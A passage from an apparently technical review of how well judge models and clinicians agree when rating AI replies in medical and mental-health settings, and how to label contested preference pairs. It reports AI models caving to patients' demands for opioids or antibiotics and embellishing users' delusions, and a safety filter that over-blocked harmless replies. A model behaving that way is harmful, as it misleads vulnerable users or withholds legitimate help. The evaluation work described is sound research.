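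This judge's prompt turned the physicians' rules into a decision tree with worked examples, and the team refined it on 132 questions that physicians had invented. The judge also received approved clinical guidance to compare each answer with. A reference solution similarly helped GPT-4 make fewer mistakes in mathematics. The same model powered the judge and the assistant, so the judge could miss the assistant's errors, although it faulted slightly more responses than the physicians did (372 against 357). The published confidence interval, 91.7–94.5%, is probably too narrow because it treats all exchanges as independent, even though each patient contributed about 11 on average.

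*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model playing an emergency doctor gives in to a patient's demands. Over ten exchanges, a simulated patient pressed for opioids for ordinary back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or a CT scan for a low-risk headache. Guidelines advise against all three. GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 1,425 of these conversations by majority vote, and two physicians independently classified 95 of them.

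The panel's kappa on whether the model gave in was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other, and the physicians' kappa with each other was also 0.936. Any two of the three therefore disagreed on only two or three of the 95 conversations. The physicians found that the model had given in about 45% of the time, so always giving the same answer would have scored badly.

The panel was worse at classifying how a model refused. One physician labeled 5 of the conversations evasive, meaning that the model neither agreed nor gave clear guidance, and the other labeled 10. The panel labeled none evasive and counted more refusals as appropriate than either physician. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 7 conversations evasive, but the other two judges never used the label, so they outvoted it. Majority voting guards against a single judge's mistakes, but it also discards a correct label if only one judge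 gives it.

Experts can disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion even when the criterion is specific and they agree that it is valid. *PRBench* gives each task 10 to 30 criteria, each covering a single point and containing everything a grader needs to know. Independent experts who reviewed the criteria agreed on their validity 93.9% of the time. Yet two experts who checked replies from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the criteria reached a kappa of only 0.59. The judges' kappa of 0.60 therefore makes them about as good as a second expert, but that is a modest standard.

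### Replies to people with psychosis

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on replies to people with delusions or hallucinations. With advice from psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. They turned published case descriptions into 16 user messages and collected replies to each from four models. Each rater answered the seven questions for all 64 replies, giving 448 verdicts per rater.

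Two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, then resolved their differences to form a consensus. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with that consensus at 0.75, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 0.68 and Kimi K2 at 0.56. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.74, so adding the two weaker judges did not improve on Gemini alone. Clinicians helped write the questions, but the raters had no clinical training. The study therefore shows how well judge models reproduce a careful lay reading of clinical criteria, and clinicians might have answered some of the questions differently.

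Agreement with the consensus varied widely between questions, which the overall figures don't show. Gemini agreed perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, and the majority vote reached 0.97. The vote reached only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 64 replies per question, but the gap is too wide to be mostly chance.

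A suggestion to see a doctor is easier to recognise than embellishment, which depends on how the reply treats the user's beliefs. When one user wrote that green shadows were trying to steal their powers, Llama 3.1 405B answered that the user could shield themselves with a barrier, "physical or metaphysical". That case is blatant, but a reply can also embellish a delusion by adopting the user's words to sound understanding. A judge that detects referrals well but embellishment poorly could approve a reply that elaborates on a delusion and then recommends a psychiatrist.

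### Empathy, safety and relevance

The largest comparison on emotional support is MentalAlign-70k, which Badawi and colleagues built from 1,000 of the exchanges they had collected. Each client message had ten replies, nine from models and one from a person. Three experts with psychiatric training and four judge models from 2024 and 2025 scored each reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, for a total of 70,000 ratings per judge. The table shows the consistency ICC, which ignores constant differences in strictness, for four of the qualities. The last column shows how much higher each judge's average empathy score was than the experts'.

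| Judge | Guidance | Empathy | Relevance | Safety | Excess on empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69 | +0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.48 | +0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.38 | +0.70 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.26 | +0.58 |

All four judge models generally scored replies higher than the experts did, especially for empathy, where GPT-4o's average was 4.78 and the experts' was 3.96. The gap was smaller for safety (0.12 to 0.25), where the experts' averages of about 4.7 left little room for higher scores. Two of the judges scored replies slightly lower than the experts did for how informative they were.

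Scoring every reply too high by the same amount wouldn't change the gaps between scores, but GPT-4o's scores were also bunched at the top of the scale. To average 4.78 out of 5, it must have given the top score at least three quarters of the time. It therefore rated most pairs of replies as equally empathetic, including many that the experts would have rated differently. GPT-4o was also the judge for PsyCoPref. If it scored the same way there, empathy rarely contributed to the score gaps that decided which pairs to keep. However, it was given all four replies at once in PsyCoPref, so it may have spread its scores more widely.

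For safety, the ICC was low for three of the four judges, and Badawi and colleagues conclude that developers cannot yet automate safety judgments reliably. The absolute-agreement ICC, which also counts differences in strictness, was even lower for these three, at 0.12 to 0.28. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, at 0.60. All the safety figures are very uncertain. For example, the interval around GPT-4o's ICC of 0.48 runs from 0.12 to 0.86.

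### Why the ICC figures are hard to apply to preference pairs

The ICC figures do not show whether a judge can rank two replies to one client. Badawi and colleagues first averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations and then compared the judge with the experts on nine averages. This removes almost all the error in individual ratings. Suppose the real differences between models have a variance of 0.1 and the error in a single rating has a variance of 1. The ICC for single replies is then:

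0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.09

Averaging over 1,000 replies divides the error variance by 1,000:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001) = 0.99

The same judge would be excellent at ranking models and close to useless at ranking individual replies.

MentalAlign-70k reports an ICC of 0.92 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's informativeness scores, which averaged only 0.10 points below the experts'. But the mean squared error was 0.83, so individual scores typically differed from the experts' by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Part of that error comes from the experts, who are not perfectly consistent. Still, PsyCoPref accepts a pair when the overall scores differ by one point, so errors of this size can easily affect its preference data unless they cancel out across its seven principles.

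Including human replies also raises the ICC for guidance. Badawi and colleagues describe each judge's nine averages as coming from nine models, but their published means are consistent only with eight models and the human replies. Those means also imply that the experts gave the human replies about 2.1 for guidance, far below the weakest model's 3.1. A judge could get much of its high ICC just by scoring the human replies lower than the models' replies for guidance.

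The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. This narrower spread lowers the ICC for safety even if the judge's errors are the same size.

By a rough calculation, if GPT-4o had made errors of the same size on safety as on guidance, the narrower spread alone would have cut its ICC from 0.85 to about 0.34. Its actual ICC for safety was 0.48, so there is no evidence here that it judged safety less accurately than guidance. For o4-mini, the same calculation predicts a fall from 0.95 to about 0.6, but the actual ICC was 0.26, so the narrow spread explains only part of the fall. Its average safety score was 4.97, which means that it gave about 97% of the replies a 5 and hardly distinguished between them.

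### Harmful sentences that experts marked

An average safety score is weak evidence of whether a judge finds the few dangerous replies. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by having experts mark the sentences they objected to. The replies to 100 questions from CounselChat came from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and human therapists. One hundred mental health professionals took part, and five of them rated each reply without knowing its source. Their ratings were fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.72 to 0.83 on the five scaled criteria.

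Li and colleagues then gave the same replies and rubric to several judge models, including GPT-5. Most judges scored the replies higher than the experts did, and their ratings of factual accuracy were often perfect or nearly perfect. Every judge gave the best possible rating for toxicity throughout. This category covered dismissive and stigmatising language as well as openly harmful content. On the toxicity scale, where 1 is best and 5 is worst, the experts' average ratings were 1.4 to 1.8 for the models' replies and 2.6 for the therapists' replies.

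When asked to copy out the problem sentences, most judge models found none of the toxic or factually wrong ones that at least two experts had marked. They found some of the unauthorised medical advice, but not consistently. This is stronger evidence against the judges than a low ICC, which can result from a narrow range of scores, because they missed specific sentences that several experts had independently objected to.

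The evidence that judges ranked the models wrongly is weaker. Li and colleagues emphasise that judges placed Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 on overall quality while the experts placed it below, but the experts' averages were effectively tied, at 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4. The experts did see a clear difference in empathy, where GPT-4 averaged 3.37 and Gemini 2.76.

A second part of *CounselBench* used simpler questions. Ten of the professionals wrote 120 client messages designed to provoke particular failures, such as recommending a specific medication, speculating about symptoms or sounding judgmental. GPT-4.1 then used a clinician's definition and an example to decide whether each of 3,240 replies contained the targeted failure. One professional checked 96 of these verdicts and agreed with 72.9% (95% interval roughly 63–81%).

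That is much lower than the agreement in the hospital study, even though GPT-4.1 also had a yes-or-no question and a written definition. Some of these failures are easy to identify, such as naming a drug, but whether a reply sounds apathetic is open to interpretation. The overall figure does not show which failures caused the disagreements. With only one professional, there is also no baseline for how often experts agree with each other.

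### Missing information

Omissions are harder to judge than harmful sentences because there is no text to flag. A patient who reads an accurate description of a drug cannot tell that it leaves out a dangerous interaction. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B notice such omissions. Each judge used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist specific to the question.

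MedExpert, one of DeLucia and colleagues' two datasets, has 540 replies to 108 questions about young adults' mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians recorded what each reply left out and how serious the omission was. The researchers counted a reply as incomplete if it had an omission worse than mild, as 34% of the replies did.

On MedExpert, the judges' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.50. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the replies, which is no better than choosing them at random.

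Showing the judges examples helped them catch more incomplete replies but barely improved their ability to tell incomplete replies from complete ones. With three examples, GPT-5 Mini caught 82% of MedExpert's incomplete replies on the three-point scale, up from 52%. Its AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.56, because it also faulted complete replies more often.

Results on the other dataset, 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, were slightly better, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.66. But the reference labels came from GPT-4.1, which graded each reply against criteria clinicians had written for that question. A high AUC therefore shows agreement with GPT-4.1's labels, which may differ from the labels clinicians would have given.

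DeLucia and colleagues left one HealthBench result out of these ranges because the comparison was circular. The judges received the clinicians' checklist, which GPT-4.1 had also used to produce the reference labels, and their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. This result still suggests that different models apply a given checklist in much the same way. On MedExpert, where the judges had to write the checklist themselves, the AUC for this method was 0.50 or 0.51.

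Even when the judges and clinicians both called a reply incomplete, they often gave different reasons. They identified the same omission in only 24.6% of these cases. Their reasons overlapped partly in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For a reply about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions rule it out. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, sorted the reasons into these groups with a few hand-labelled examples as a guide.

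DPO receives only the judge's verdict, so a correct preference label is useful even if the judge reached it for the wrong reason. But a judge that checks for the wrong omissions will be right only when those happen to coincide with the important ones. The reasons also matter if a developer uses them to rewrite replies, because the new version would add the warning signs the judge marked as missing and still leave out the falling weights.

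When the judges faulted replies that the clinicians accepted, it was most often for a gap that the clinicians considered inessential (50–81% of these cases, depending on the rubric). A judge that does this would probably favour replies that mention every possible complication. When the judges missed an incomplete reply, 49–77% of their explanations contained no sign of the clinician's concern.

The study is a limited guide to preference data. AUC compares replies to different questions, whereas a preference pair contains two replies to the same question. The judges also scored replies one at a time, and a judge comparing two replies might detect that only one contains an important warning. Only one of the judges, GPT-5 Mini, was a recent commercial model.

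### Newer judges

Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) used four that were current in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Solar Pro 4. It compared two versions of a Korean system that explains health check-up results. One version sent each question to a single specialised agent, while the other could divide it among several. The judges scored both versions' answers to 120 questions about invented patients.

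All four judge models gave the multi-agent version a higher average score, and two human evaluators preferred it in 66.7% and 68.3% of direct comparisons. On individual judgments, the judges' kappa with the evaluators ranged from 0.36 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 between the two evaluators. As in MentalAlign-70k, judges and humans agreed more easily on which system was better than on particular answers.

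The evaluators in this comparison were quality-assurance specialists rather than clinicians. Their agreement may partly reflect a shared way of checking answers, and a judge that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong about the medicine. But the new judges also did not agree reliably with one another. Kappas between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across the seven parts of the rubric. The judges also differed in strictness. GPT-6 Sol gave the single-agent version's answers an average score of 1.46 out of 2, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave them 1.70, so a fixed cutoff would pass different answers depending on the judge.

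### What the pattern means for preference labels

Across these studies, judge models do best when a criterion refers to something a reader can point to and experts have already written down what to look for. They do worse when they have to decide how a reply would affect a client or work out what is missing. Part of the evidence that performance depends on the question as well as the model comes from judges tested in more than one study. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on the surgical assistant but poorly on counselling safety. On legal and financial criteria, o4-mini matched a second expert, but it gave nearly every counselling reply the top safety score.

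The studies differ in their measures, samples and experts, so this is not a controlled comparison. The surgical judge also had access to clinical guidance, which may have helped as much as the definite criteria did. The psychosis study avoids these problems because the same judges and raters answered all seven questions about the same replies. The judges' agreement with the consensus still varied widely between questions.

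The pattern suggests that in a procedure like PsyCoPref's, developers could have clinicians list definite harms and then ask the judge about each one separately, instead of asking it to rate "avoidance of harm" from 1 to 5. The judge could be asked whether the reply tells the client to stop a prescribed medicine, whether it states a diagnosis, and whether it fails to recommend urgent help when the client mentions a plan for suicide. The safety veto described earlier would then depend on questions that judges answer comparatively well.

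A good judge can still produce mostly false alarms if unsafe replies are rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 replies are unsafe and that a judge has the same error rates as the one in the surgical study. It would catch about 180 of the 200 unsafe replies, but it would also flag about 530 of the 9,800 safe ones, so only a quarter of its flags would be correct. The developer could keep all the flagged replies from being "chosen" and lose only about 5% of the safe replies. But clinicians should confirm the flags before the developer labels any of these replies "rejected" in new safety pairs, because about three quarters of them would be safe.

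Experts probably have to write the checklists for omissions, and the judge would then only have to check each reply against the list. Hiring experts for this is affordable for the most dangerous messages, because one checklist works for every reply to the same message. PsyCoPref has 529 crisis and safety messages. If each checklist took ten minutes to write, writing all of them would take about 88 hours and cost about $5,300 at the $60 an hour its therapists earned.

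Empathy is harder to reduce to a checklist. When a judge model gives most replies a 5 for empathy, the data doesn't show which of those replies are more empathetic, so experts' time is best used comparing replies with the same score directly.

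## When experts disagree with one another

An expert's verdict is a useful check on a judge model only if other experts would mostly agree with it. In mental health they often disagree, as in the therapy study by Beikzadeh and colleagues. Experts may disagree because they read the instructions differently, made mistakes, or wanted different things from a reply, and each cause needs a different remedy.

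### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely psychiatrists agree when they score a model's replies. The researchers, mostly from Stanford University, presented the study at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They wrote 90 prompts covering ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or colluding with delusions, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered the prompts, producing 360 replies.

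Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric and practising on other replies. Each then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. The table shows their average scores for four of the factors, with the single-rater, absolute-agreement ICC.

| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
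| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The lowest and highest ICCs of all eight factors are in this table, so agreement was poor throughout.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the psychiatrists' three scores for each reply lay from their average. The typical distance was 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, about the same for those that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Two 4s and a 5 give a distance of 0.44, so the psychiatrists disagreed about ADHD replies roughly as much as if one of them always differed by a point. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the two categories come from opposite ends of a list of ten, so a chance difference is more likely than the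 p-value suggests.

### The boundaries factor

The "boundaries and disclaimers" rating covered how clearly a reply explained the model's limits and recommended professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2. In an interview afterwards, Rater C said that a high score required the reply to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

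The interviews also revealed broader differences in outlook. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided harm. Rater B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed replies that were safe but cold. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually cannot know. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

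The rubric may have caused part of the disagreement on boundaries. It defines a 2 as a reply with no disclaimer that also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI meets half of each definition. Rater C based scores for such replies on the missing disclaimer and Rater A on the referral, and the rubric supports both readings.

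### Is the disagreement principled?

The evidence that the psychiatrists differed on principle is strongest for boundaries, where Rater C stated a rule and the scores fit it. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study cannot separate an outlook from a personal habit. The psychiatrists explained their reasoning after scoring, when it is easy to find a coherent reason for inconsistent scoring. Nobody scored the same reply twice, so the study cannot show how often each psychiatrist would have disagreed with their own earlier score.

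Jafari and colleagues argue for a coherent outlook partly by treating Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most danger. This seems to be a misreading, because the rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. Rater C therefore found the replies safer than the other two raters did, but less empathetic and less open about their limits.

The factors were also broad, and the psychiatrists did not always distinguish between them. Their scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91. Most replies were fairly safe, so the scores fell in a narrow range, which lowers the ICC, as it did in MentalAlign-70k.

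Differences in strictness lower the absolute-agreement ICC further, although they matter much less for preference pairs. For boundaries, the three raters' averages have a variance of 0.82. The published counts suggest that a typical rater's scores varied around that rater's own average with a variance of about 0.4, for a total of roughly 1.2. An ICC of 0.087 then means that real differences between replies account for about 0.10. Without the differences in strictness, the ICC would be:

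0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25

That is still poor, but about three times the published figure.

Differences in strictness can also explain the negative Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries (−0.203). If two raters gave every reply a 4 and a third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be −0.5, even though each rater scored all the replies the same. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low.

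Some of the disagreement had little to do with clinical judgment. The paper acknowledges that the psychiatrists' scores partly reflected their views on whether AI should support people with mental health problems at all. Whether a chatbot must keep reminding users that it is an AI is partly a question of product policy, and a developer can settle it with a written rule.

A larger group gave similar results. *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The original three were therefore probably not an unusual group. The poll does not show that the same three outlooks caused the split, since unclear questions could also have produced it.

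### What averaging can and cannot do

Averaging can make scores more reliable. If one rater has an ICC of r, the average of k similar raters has an ICC of:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three raters, this gives 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening. Reaching 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues count as excellent, would take 32 psychiatrists for boundaries and 8 for active listening. That is possible in principle, but few developers could afford it.

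However, a high ICC would only mean that another 32 psychiatrists would arrive at nearly the same average, not that the average is a good standard for a reply. So Jafari and colleagues are right that averaging cannot resolve a difference in values, but much of the disagreement they measured may have other causes.

### Much higher agreement on suicide risk

Clinicians agreed much more in a study of VERA-MH, a chatbot safety test developed at the American mental health company Spring Health, although it covers suicide risk, one of the most contested subjects. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), models played ten kinds of users with different levels of suicide risk, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 played the chatbot. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each of the 90 conversations.

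The clinicians rated five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. They used a form with 30 specific items to rate each aspect as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant. One serious failure was enough for a rating of "high potential for harm".

The clinicians agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 75% of cases. GPT-4o, using the same form, agreed with their consensus at 0.81. But a consensus is easier to match than one person, and when Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o to the group as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. Three newer judges matched the consensus about equally well, at 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet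 4.5.

Although overall agreement was high, the judge models missed 15–23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus placed under "high potential for harm", depending on the model. When the clinicians disagreed with one another, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", probably because a single item on the form could decide the rating.

### Rubric, task or range of quality

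The best evidence for the effect of the rubric comes from an earlier trial of the same test. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians with little training used a rubric whose categories were hard to tell apart. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. In the 2026 study, this happened in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%. The clinicians and conversations had changed too, so the rubric and training may not explain the whole improvement. But both studies dealt with suicide risk, so the drop in disagreement suggests that experts can agree on it.

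The later rubric also settles the question that divided Raters A and C. It rates a chatbot that never mentions being an AI as "suboptimal" and one that diagnoses the user as having "high potential for harm". A clinician with Rater C's views could apply this rule while thinking it too lenient. The high agreement therefore shows that clinicians can follow a shared standard, even if some would have chosen a different one.

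The sample's range of quality made a high alpha easier to achieve. The ratings were 31% best practice, 34% suboptimal, 24% high potential for harm and 12% not relevant. Two clinicians rating at random in these proportions would agree 28% of the time, so their actual agreement of 83% gives an alpha of 0.77. If 90% of the ratings had been best practice and the rest suboptimal, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 83% would have given an alpha of about 0.06. This example is extreme, because agreement would probably rise in such an easy sample, but it shows how much of the gap between the two studies could come from the range of quality in their samples.

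Some researchers deliberately include replies that vary widely in quality. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) asked clinicians to rate replies drawn from all ten levels of a judge's safety score. This is a good way to test whether a judge recognises bad replies, but the resulting agreement would be higher than one should expect on a dataset in which most replies are competent.

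How much experts agree depends on what they are asked to judge, even when the experts and replies stay the same. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies for how far they soothed, reframed or endorsed. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Agreement can be even lower when experts choose a favourite. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts chose among model-written replies that followed different principles of cognitive behavioural therapy, and their kappa never exceeded 0.123. That task is closer to labelling preference pairs than the VERA-MH task is.

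Company guidelines do not guarantee high agreement either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides to desirable and undesirable behaviour, which the company reviewed with outside experts. Clinicians still agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half of the replies were desirable, that would be a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, between the results of the two main studies.

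The 0.77 for VERA-MH may also be higher than other clinicians would achieve. All six raters worked for Spring Health, had trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. According to the preprint of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the researchers were employees and shareholders of the company behind the test. Separating the effects of rubric, task and sample would require one group of clinicians to rate the same replies with both rubrics.

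### When an average matches no expert's view

Suppose a client writes that they have started cutting themselves again, do not want to die, and want help to stop. Two experts, one with Rater A's outlook and one with Rater B's, score three replies.

| Reply | Safety-first expert | Engagement-focused expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis number and urges the client to call | 5 | 1 | 3 |
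| Asks what led to the last episode and plans for the next urge | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Offers sympathy and says that help is available | 4 | 4 | 4 |

PsyCoPref's one-point rule turns the averages into two preference pairs, with the vague third reply "chosen" in both. Neither expert considers it the best, and each would reverse one of the labels. The other two replies tie and form no pair, so the data omit the comparison on which the experts disagree most. A model trained on many such cases would learn to give vague replies.

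A reply that both experts find acceptable may be a sensible choice when nobody knows much about the client. But the developer should choose it deliberately, not just because it scores highest when the experts' ratings are combined. The developer could also generate a fourth reply that gives the crisis number and asks about the last episode. If both experts prefer it, the developer no longer has to choose between them.

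### Ways to label contested pairs

**Discussing each case** works when one expert has overlooked something or misread the rubric. *MiraMind* (2025), a test of mental health reasoning, settled disagreements this way, while *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) had a third psychiatrist decide. Both methods rely on there being a better answer to find. If the experts differ in outlook, the result may depend on who is more senior or more persistent. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions can produce conformity, so experts should record their own labels first.

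**Taking the majority** assumes that the minority is mistaken, or that the panel represents the wider profession. In the example, the two experts disagree, so the label would depend on the outlook of the third expert the developer hired. A majority can also outvote the only expert who noticed a danger. For definite harms, it is safer to let one expert's objection keep a reply from being labeled "chosen" until someone has reviewed it.

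**Keeping every expert's label** preserves information about how much they disagree. If two of three experts prefer a reply, developers can train a reward model to predict a two-thirds probability that the reply is preferred, instead of certainty. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a difference in reward of ln 2, or about 0.69. This assumes that the panel's split resembles the split among experts in general, and a panel of three gives only a rough estimate of that. A single reward also still combines experts' different outlooks into one number. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they begin, so that developers can store the labels by outlook.

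**Training on separate objectives** can involve a reward model for each expert outlook as well as for each criterion, so a crisis service could give more weight to the safety-first model. This assumes that there are enough labels for each model and that experts can judge the criteria separately, though the correlation of 0.91 between the two harm factors casts doubt on the second assumption. Someone also has to set the weights, which is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot because no one can know in advance whether the next user will be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

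**Dropping contested pairs** takes the least work and does little damage if the responses in each pair differ only in tone. But the remaining pairs must still cover the subject. If experts disagree most about suicide and self-harm, dropping these pairs removes examples on topics where a dataset like PsyCoPref already has very few. A developer can instead send the contested pairs to more experts, or use them to decide which conversations the finished system should pass to a person.

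**Adopting a stated clinical policy** means deciding the disputed question once, in writing, and labelling every pair accordingly. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) did this with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. In a pilot with 19 messages, the trainees' kappa on whether a reply needed a crisis resource was only 0.51. All their disagreements on this came from two unclear definitions, including whether "harm to self" covered self-injury without suicidal intent. One trainee decided in writing that it did. Replies in such conversations must now include 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers.

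In the example, this policy would rule out the second and third replies. The first would pass if the number it gave was 988, and so would a fourth reply that gave 988 and asked a question. The expert who favors engagement might still dislike the rule, but would know which rule had decided the label and could argue for changing it.

Relying on a policy means assuming that its writers have the necessary authority and expertise. Lyu and colleagues caution that two clinicians' rules do not represent broad clinical agreement. They resolved differences on 52 of their 94 labelled messages by using the more experienced trainee's label, so the reference labels largely reflect one person's views.

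A filter based on a policy can also unexpectedly block harmless replies. Lyu and colleagues built such a filter from their rules and tested it on replies to 500 borderline prompts that most of a set of safety models had considered harmless. After they revised the filter, it blocked 16% of the replies, up from 6%. The rule changes accounted for only 6 of the 50 additional blocks. Most of the rest came from rewording the questions that a model answered about each conversation, combined with a default that treated unclear answers as signs of danger. A developer should therefore test a policy on harmless messages before using it to label thousands of pairs.

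One dataset can combine these methods, for example by using a written policy for crisis numbers and separate expert labels for warmth. The policy will also need updating. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the Spring Health test, predicts that its rubric will keep changing as the consensus on best practice develops. A developer who has kept each expert's original labels and reasons can apply a new policy to the old pairs with far less repeated work.

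## Systematic biases of judge models and how to test for them

Even when a written policy settles what a label should mean, details that no policy mentions, such as the order or length of two replies, can sway a judge model. These errors are systematic, which makes them the most harmful kind in training, but developers rarely look for them. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 36 did not test for any bias. Three tested the effect of order, and only one tested the effect of length.

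### Why leniency cancels but a taste for a style does not

A judge's score for a reply can be split into four parts:

score = q + c + b·f + e

Here q is the quality an expert would see and c is the leniency the judge shows every reply. The letter f stands for the amount of some irrelevant feature, such as length, and b for the points the judge adds per unit of it. Random error is e. When two replies to the same prompt compete, the gap between their scores is:

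(q₁ − q₂) + b(f₁ − f₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The leniency c cancels, so inflated empathy scores like GPT-4o's do little harm until they reach the top of the scale. The term with b remains whenever the replies differ in the feature.

Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, so a 450-word reply gains 0.6 points over a 150-word one. Under PsyCoPref's one-point rule, the long reply becomes "chosen" if it is really better by 0.4 points, while the short reply has to be better by 1.6. The filter would keep many narrow wins for long replies and drop most wins for short ones.

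A judge can inflate some scores more than others. In Pakull and colleagues' audit of German hospital texts, the judge gpt-oss-120b rated almost every report summary as more succinct than the clinicians did, by 1.31 points on average. Such a consistent bias would mostly cancel when two summaries are compared. The judge also overrated the accuracy of many summaries, though not all. If it did so because it missed errors, only the summaries with errors received inflated accuracy scores, which would bias comparisons in their favor.

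### Order

A pairwise judge reads both replies as one continuous text, and its training doesn't guarantee the same verdict when the replies swap places. To test for order bias, which most papers call position bias, developers show the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different reply each time, and the verdict counts as a flip.

Studies report either the share of verdicts that flip or the judge's overall lean towards one slot, and the two can differ a lot. Let f₁ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first slot both times, and f₂ the share in which it picks the second slot both times. Without ties, the first slot wins this share of all comparisons:

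0.5 + (f₁ − f₂) / 2

A judge with 15% of each kind flips on 30% of pairs but has no lean at all.

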